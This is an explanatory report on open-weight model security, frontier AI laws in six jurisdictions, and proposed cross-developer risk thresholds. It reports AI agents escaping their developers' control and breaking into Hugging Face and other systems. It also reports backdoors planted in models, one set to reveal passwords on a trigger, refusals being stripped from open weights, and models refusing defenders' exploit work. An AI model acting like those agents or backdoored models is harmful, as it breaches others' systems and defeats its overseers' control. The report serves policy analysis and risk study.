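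A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes over the host's duties. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published for such businesses in October 2026. Each business must decide who may use the model and how often, filter requests and answers, and have people oversee risky actions. It must also keep watching for new ways to misuse the model, because a retrained version may come too late.

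The guidance tells businesses to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a file matches the one its developer published. Ordinary testing can miss tampering. The security firm ProjectDiscovery showed this by hiding a backdoor in a small Qwen model that made it reveal a project's passwords in response to a particular trigger. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

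These were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A signature also can't show whether the original developer was honest. F5 Labs, a security research group, points out that developers of open-weight models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't rule out hidden behaviour present from the start.

That worry is one reason Chinese models have become a political issue in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies large and small were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples, listed in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing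 the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

Such a ban could protect government systems from a backdoor, but it would do little about misuse, because criminals could still download Chinese models. Replacing Chinese open models with equally capable American ones wouldn't reduce misuse either, unless the American developers filtered their training data better or held back the most dangerous models.

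### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News. But they argued that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in that month is their best example. When closed models blocked the work, the company turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse exploit tasks, and refusals of that kind would have hindered the investigation.

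Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls the claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defenses.

One investigation shows that an open model can help a skilled defender, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. A closed service for verified defenders would have helped only if Hugging Face had gained access before the break-in, because a company under attack can't wait days for approval. It also may not want to send evidence to an outside firm. Running an open model on the company's own servers avoids both problems.

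Open models also have benefits outside security. AISI notes that once a business has its own copy of a model, the provider can't change or withdraw it, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, considers restrictions on open models more dangerous than the models themselves, because restrictions could hold back innovation and give officials more power over access to information.

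### The case for limits

Anthropic didn't sign the July letter. Days later, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely to him. More researchers can study an open model, but any safeguards they develop protect only the copies whose owners choose to apply them.

Critics see a commercial motive in such warnings. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies have real safety concerns but are also anxious about cheaper Chinese rivals. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft earns money by hosting them.

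MacCarthy thinks banning open models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but that the US government's risk reviews should cover them. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the same testing.

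Reviewing an open model's safeguards can be useful even if users can remove them. Reviewers can test what the model does once its refusals are gone, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release on that result. MacCarthy answers the objection that such review is pointless differently, arguing that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the account.

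Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a dangerous model once it is public. MacCarthy answers that most people would need Hugging Face or a large cloud company to get or run the model, and both are subject to American law. A ban would probably reduce casual use considerably, but it would do much less to stop people who already have a copy or use servers abroad, which is why MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China.

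The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. A schedule could make the lag more predictable for defenders, but only for American models, and Chinese developers could still release theirs sooner.

### Debate within China

China's leaders have encouraged open models but also worry about them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China. The Wire China argues that openness has so far suited both Beijing and the Chinese industry, but that limits may now be necessary.

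Chinese developers don't publish all their models either. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. Z.ai also limited access to GLM-5.3 at first, and Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of these choices may have been commercial, since a developer can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. But because the strongest open models are Chinese, if a few Chinese companies kept their best models closed, open models everywhere could take longer to match closed ones, whatever rules the United States adopts.

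## How legal duties and thresholds differ between jurisdictions

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models are recent and vary widely. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require parts of it by law. By December, the European Union, South Korea, China and California had rules in force, New York and Illinois had passed laws that were not yet in force, and Australia had announced a plan. An open-weight model can be subject to several of these regimes or to none of them.

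### Six regimes compared

The California row follows the state's statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York row follows that state's statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The European row combines the AI Act with *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Korean row follows the AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, and the Chinese row follows the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. The Australian row follows *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of Australia's plan by the law firm Piper Alderman.

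| Regime | Trigger | Harm covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Basic duties from about 10<sup>23</sup> training operations; full duties from 10<sup>25</sup>, or if the EU's AI Office designates a model | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harm to society such as mass manipulation or rights violations | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure |
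| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; fuller duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Similar framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years |
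| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus tests of how advanced and risky the system is; separate rules for high-impact uses | Threats to life, physical safety and basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report the results to the government |
| China, Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China; no compute threshold | Threats to state security and public order, illegal content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and intellectual property | Use lawful training data; stop illegal content; pass a security assessment and register if the service can sway public opinion |
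| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI", not yet defined | "Serious risks", not yet defined | Secure models; manage serious risks; allow independent evaluation; report incidents rapidly; publish a framework; keep up with new standards |

| Regime | Open weights | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Exempt from some documentation duties below the 10<sup>25</sup> tier, but not within it | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
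| California | No exemption | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | No exemption | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | No exemption | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
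| China | Same rules for services built on open and closed models | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Mostly set by other laws; can include suspending the service | In force since August 2023 |
| Australia | Not yet announced | A proposed new regulator | "Significant", with no figure | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law |

The start dates for the American laws come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation.

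In California and New York, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Companies below the laws' revenue limit that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must also publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents. But the main fines in both laws apply only to companies above that limit, so smaller companies face little penalty for ignoring these duties.

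### A tenfold gap between compute triggers

The EU's full duties apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California's law. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's database listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. On those figures, the EU's duties cover about eighteen models and California's law covers three.

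The count of three models for California is probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used and a database of estimates therefore misses some models. None of the three is Anthropic's, but the company has written a separate framework to meet legal requirements of this kind, which suggests it thinks California's law applies to it.

The American compute threshold comes from an order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. CSIS notes that state legislators kept using it and that EU negotiators also used it as a reference point before settling on a lower one. A high threshold spares smaller developers the paperwork, but as training becomes more efficient, an open-weight model could catch up with frontier models while staying below the threshold.

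The EU has a partial remedy, since the AI Office can designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer can also argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. California's legislators considered a weaker measure, which would have required the Attorney General to report to them if smaller developers became dangerous, but they dropped it. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that it might then need to pass another law.

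The American laws also count later training by the same developer. If a company uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the laws apply. This closes a loophole, because developers now get much of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning.

### What counts as serious harm

California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than its numerical thresholds suggest. The harm must come from a single incident, so five separate attacks costing $300 million each would not qualify, even though they total $1.5 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step seems to fall outside that clause, however much damage it does. Several developers' own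 frameworks do cover models that assist such attacks.

The definition includes a well-designed exclusion that lets a developer disregard the risk from information people can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of this kind. This allows a limited version of the marginal risk argument. A developer can't dismiss the risk from information its model provides on the grounds that a rival's model also provides it, so the accepted level of risk, at least for information, can't keep rising from one release to the next.

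The EU's code covers more kinds of harm, which affects what a company must report. The next table shows how the reporting rules apply to three hypothetical incidents.

| Incident | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| AI agents break into another company's systems; nobody is hurt and the damage is modest | 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Usually no report | Usually no report |
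| A model seriously disrupts a power grid; nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion | 2 days | Usually no report | Usually no report |

The second row resembles the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the American laws, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A company might still have to report such an intrusion if the model deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The European deadline might not have applied either, because OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models that the company had not put on the market.

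China's regulators had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before they issued the Interim Measures, which treat a chatbot largely as another source of public information. Özcan and colleagues find that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and user rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

Under China's 2024 technical standard TC260-003, a provider prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Over-refusal is sensible to measure, and none of the other five regimes has a numerical limit on it. But the standard's list of 31 risks is mostly about politics, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights, so a model could pass while still giving useful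 help with a pathogen.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the dangers of weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and doesn't bind developers.

### Why California enforces each company's own framework

SB 53 lets each large developer set the level of danger at which it must act. The developer has to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines its thresholds and what it does when a model may have reached one. It must then follow that framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it doesn't.

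Part of the explanation is political. An earlier bill by the same senator, SB 1047, would have imposed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Many companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Most of the large developers already had frameworks by then, so a law requiring them to publish and follow one was much easier to pass.

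There is also a serious argument for SB 53's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that lawmakers may lock in a bad rule if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

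A law that holds companies to their own safety promises can impose different duties on each. Suppose company A promises never to release a model that gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, while company B promises to "consider further measures" for such a model. If both release one without safeguards, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't. A cautious legal department would therefore prefer vague wording.

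Neither California's law nor New York's sets a minimum for how strict a developer's framework must be. New York's may reduce this problem slightly, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each required subject, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

Under the California law, a company can change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new version doesn't have to be as protective as the old one, so a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would be lawful if the company published and justified it in time. The law does punish materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

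California's fines are small for the companies most likely to face them. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. California can seek a penalty for each violation, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine, but the gap between California's penalties and the EU's is still very large.

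### One model under every regime

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and publishes the weights for anyone to download. An American cloud company hosts an unchanged copy. A German business uses that service to run a chatbot for its customers in Germany.

| Regime | Chinese developer | American host | German business |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full duties, because the model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> | Probably none as a model provider, while the copy is unchanged | Duties for its own product, such as making clear that customers are talking to an AI |
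| California | None; the model used one-fifth of the trigger amount | None | None |
| New York | None, for the same reason | None | None |
| South Korea | None; the model is too small and isn't used there | None | None |
| China | Content and registration duties for any public service it runs in China, but none for the German use | None | None |
| Australia | None yet | None yet | None yet |

The EU is the only one of the six jurisdictions that imposes frontier safety duties on the developer of this model. Offering the weights for download in the EU places the model on the European market, even if the download is free. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, appoint a representative in the EU, and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption for open models doesn't apply because it excludes models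 with systemic risk.

The developer might try to avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from the release. Under the Commission's guidelines, responsibility for the model would then pass to whoever built it into a product and put that product on the European market, in this case the German business. It would have to evaluate a model it didn't train and may know little about.

The host's legal position changes if it retrains the model heavily. The guidelines set a rough threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, here about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a host could offer a copy without them and stay below the threshold.

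None of the six regimes clearly requires the host to check accounts, filter requests to its copy of the model or look for suspicious patterns across customers to catch dangerous misuse, though only the host can do these things. The developer has the legal duty but can't see what happens on someone else's servers. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code takes this difficulty into account and encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that use their models.

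Enforcing the developer's duty would be hard too. The Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from the market. But a developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore the fine, and withdrawing the model wouldn't remove copies that people already have. The Commission would probably achieve more by asking the host and the sites that distribute the weights to cooperate.

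If the developer had used ten times as much computing power, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the American laws would also apply to it, though New York's would apply only if the model operated there. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million, it would have to publish a framework. The host would still have no duties under California's law, because a "frontier developer" is whoever trained the model. If the German business downloaded the weights and ran them itself, there would be no host.

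China's rules still have some effect on the German customers. A developer that also offers the model to the Chinese public has a reason to train it to refuse politically sensitive questions, and the model keeps that training wherever its weights are used. A German user might therefore find that the model tends to avoid discussing Chinese politics but helps with a software exploit.

### Who signed the European code

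The AI Act describes its duties for the largest models only in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply, and have to convince the AI Office by other means that they do.

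The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, shows how the main developers responded:

| Response | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with a number of smaller companies |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the first list | DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers |

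Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to CSIS, other companies said the code's rule on outside evaluators went beyond the Act. In the final version, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The exception for companies that can't find evaluators could become important, because few organisations can test a frontier model well.

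Mistral, which is known for open weights, signed the code. But most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, none of which was on the list of signatories. So the code has the least support among the developers whose models lose most of their safeguards after release.

### California's first year

There is still little evidence about whether SB 53 makes models safer. Singer and colleagues mostly set out the decisions officials have to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. They call the law a critical first step and want California to build its capacity to test models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The group knows the subject well but isn't fully detached from it. Since working on the study, one of the study's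 writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet see how many reports companies have filed. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

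California's largest AI case so far partly supports this. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and related incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

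The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the claims the same way. If most of the 80 incidents hurt nobody, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report them. The older, general laws could make up for this only after other companies had been attacked.

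California is already moving away from letting each AI company set its own standards. In September, Governor Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent AI audits and a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, a report he had commissioned recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

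CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the report recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and suggests that officials, not companies, might choose each company's auditor. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs they evaluate. Legislators can't introduce bills based on the report's recommendations until 7 December.

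### The case for different rules in different places

Some people think this variety is useful. Nobody yet knows which rules work, so a single worldwide law could repeat one mistake everywhere. If Illinois requires outside evaluations and California doesn't, officials can compare the results and copy whatever works better. CSIS describes American states as laboratories in this sense. Strict rules can also spread without a treaty, because a company that wants to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on other countries' products.

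Jurisdictions have copied a lot from each other's laws but learned little from the results. New York used California's definitions and nearly all of its framework duties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. But New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, less than three months after California's law took effect, which was too soon for anyone to know how well that law worked.

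The copying also tended to weaken the rules. New York's original bill required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither. California added outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before passing it. Illinois kept them, so it may be possible to compare it with the other two states in a few years.

Since the summer of 2026, governments have moved toward stricter rules, mostly in response to accidents. Australia announced its plan the same day it published a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. California's recommendations followed attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies. New York's shorter reporting deadline may also have encouraged California to consider a 48-hour deadline, though the published recommendations don't establish that.

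The evidence for market pull is mixed. Most large American developers signed the EU's code, and OpenAI wrote one framework to cover both European and Californian rules, which suggests companies prefer one set of procedures to several. But the states did not adopt the EU's lower compute threshold or its wider list of harms, and South Korea also set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

CSIS doubts that the similarities among these laws come from a Brussels effect. Many of the same researchers, companies and campaigners worked on several of the texts between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. People who had already agreed that developers should publish frameworks and assess risks could have produced similar laws in both places without either market influencing the other.

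Market pull should also be weakest for open-weight models. A company that sells subscriptions in Germany loses money if the EU shuts it out, but a developer that gives its model away has much less to lose. It may still care about its reputation or want to sell a hosted version in Europe later. A strict European rule can still improve an open model everywhere if the developer filters its training data once and publishes the same weights worldwide.

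Differing rules also raise compliance costs. A small developer may need lawyers in several places to work out whether it must report the same incident within two days, 72 hours or 15 days, while for a large company the duplicated paperwork is a minor expense. California and New York have tried to limit this duplication by allowing companies to satisfy their incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal rule, if Congress or a federal agency creates one.

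## Attempts to measure risk in the same way across developers

Laws and safety frameworks measure danger in units that are hard to compare. The EU counts training operations, California counts deaths and dollars of damage from a single incident, and most companies describe what a model can do. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to convert these measures into common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They proposed working rules for cyberattacks and AI research but found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

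### Expected harm

For misuse, the method estimates how much harm a model would add in a year. An analyst divides the danger into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and multiplies three numbers for each:

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The analyst does this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without AI, then subtracts the second result from the first. The sum over all pathways is the harm the model would add as an ordinary public service. Multiplying by a number s adjusts it for other release conditions:

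added harm = s × (harm with AI − harm without AI).

This puts OpenAI's ability-based threshold and Google DeepMind's harm-based one on the same scale.

### One pathway under different release conditions

Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues start with 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half of them succeed and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a public model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra ones would succeed. The added harm is

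5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The next table applies the paper's multipliers to this pathway and gives its totals for all ten pathways.

| Release condition | Multiplier for this pathway | Added harm, this pathway | Added harm, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
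| Vetted users only | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in the Californian and New York laws. The totals for open weights and both kinds of public service are far above it, while those for vetted access and internal use are below it.

Whether vetted access passes depends almost entirely on the multiplier, which is the share of exposure that remains after vetting. If that share were 10% instead of 0.9%, this one pathway would add $1.2 billion and vetted access would fail too. The multiplier varies by attacker, from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

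For all ten pathways together, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level with a public service. Anterola and colleagues call this a target for auditors and don't claim that any company meets it. To check, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks work, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Much of that information may not be public.

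### How far to trust the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the numbers themselves. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The split among the ten pathways is their own assumption, chosen so that the parts add up to $500 billion.

They are most confident in the verdict on public services, because the total is still $13.6 billion at the low end of that interval. But this check varies only one input, and the assumed 10% rise in attempts matters just as much. If the model led to about 400 extra ransomware attempts on large companies instead of 5,000, that pathway would add less than $1 billion.

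The chance of success is also uncertain. The 60% estimate comes from a simulated attack, described below. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied estimates for each stage of a real attack and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. Using that figure, the pathway adds $1.7 billion as a public service, just above the threshold.

Some of the choices lower the estimate. The $12 billion covers only the extra attacks. If the gangs behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model and raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. Other choices raise the estimate, such as leaving out defenders who use AI to find flaws or stop phishing. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from common, low-skilled attacks, the total for a public service would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

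The comparison with $1 billion is a bigger problem. The laws apply that limit to a single incident, while the method adds up the damage from a year of separate attacks. In the ransomware example, each of the 3,000 attacks costs $4 million, far below the legal limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference, but a yearly limit needs its own justification. One billion dollars is 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime. A government might reasonably accept more than that from a technology with large benefits, or it might accept less.

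The result also depends little on advanced hacking. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm if offered as a public service, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Taken literally, this estimate would rule out public access to models much weaker than Mythos Preview. Either societies already tolerate far more added harm than the method allows, or the estimates for common crime are too high.

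Another difficulty arises when several companies have similar models. The method compares each model with a world without AI, so it could assign the same $12 billion in harm to each of five models. Many of the same criminals would be using them, so the five results can't be added together to get the harm from the whole industry. The advantage of this comparison is that the accepted level of risk can't ratchet up as it can under marginal risk arguments.

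### The proposed cyber floor

The cyber floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network rather than on the dollar figures. An AI agent has to get from a fixed starting point to control of the network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero", with a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

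The table gives the results Anterola and colleagues collected. The last column adds the 95% confidence interval for each model's true completion rate, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method they propose.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
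| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed the floor in April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The difference between 2 and 6 completions is weak evidence that the models differ in ability, because two equally able models would show a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed only 3 of 10 attempts.

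### Does the statistical rule add anything?

Under the proposed rule, a model crosses the floor when the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. Anterola and colleagues included this condition to keep one lucky run from deciding the verdict, but it doesn't prevent that.

The lower end of the interval is the smallest true completion rate that would still give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as good as the one observed. For one success in n runs, that rate p satisfies

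1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975<sup>1/n</sup>.

With 10 runs, p is 0.25%, and with 100 runs it is 0.025%. It shrinks as the number of runs grows but never reaches zero. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", however many runs there are.

To guard against a lucky run, the lower end of the confidence interval would have to exceed some positive number. At 1%, a model would need 2 successes in 10 runs and GPT-5.5 would still cross the threshold, but at 5% a model would need 3 and GPT-5.5 would fall short. Anterola and colleagues avoided choosing such a number because they would have had to defend it.

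"At least one success" is a reasonable trigger, because a model that has completed the attack once can do it, unless someone made a mistake in scoring. The more serious risk is that a test misses the ability, and that risk depends on the number of runs. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. Developers that tested thoroughly would therefore be more likely to cross the floor, and a developer that wanted to avoid it could run the test fewer times. To prevent this, all developers have to use the same number of runs, chosen in advance.

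Ten runs per model are probably too few to measure low success rates. Anterola and colleagues list the Claude and Codex models that never completed the attack as having rates below 5%, but 0 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 5% takes about 60 runs without a success. A high rate is still unlikely for those models, because on average they stopped halfway through the attack or earlier.

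The computing budget matters for a similar reason. In the research behind the test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time at 100 million might succeed at 500 million, and a criminal group could pay for that. A fixed budget makes the results comparable, but a model below the floor could still be dangerous. The software that connects each model to its tools also has to be the same.

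Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts. If the testers used the floor's budget and setup, the rule would have required Moonshot to strengthen the model's safeguards after that single success. With open weights, however, users could soon remove those safeguards.

The test also has gaps. Every run begins with the same way into the network, so it doesn't measure how well a model gets in by other means. Once all the leading models can complete the attack, the floor won't show differences between them. Anterola and colleagues therefore want further thresholds, such as one for finding unknown flaws. One team of AI agents has already found 203 of these in open-source software. In a possible test for the next level, models try to exploit 1,507 real flaws, and the best model had exploited about 20% of them. Anterola and colleagues don't say what score should count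 as reaching that level.

### Why there is no biological floor

In principle, the same formula works for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one.

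This limits how much an attacker gains from better information. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and a 5% chance of succeeding at each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.125%. An AI model that made planning perfect would only double it, to 0.25%. But if the attacker could try two independent routes through one of the laboratory stages, the chance at that stage would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Treating every stage as a single obstacle therefore underestimates the danger.

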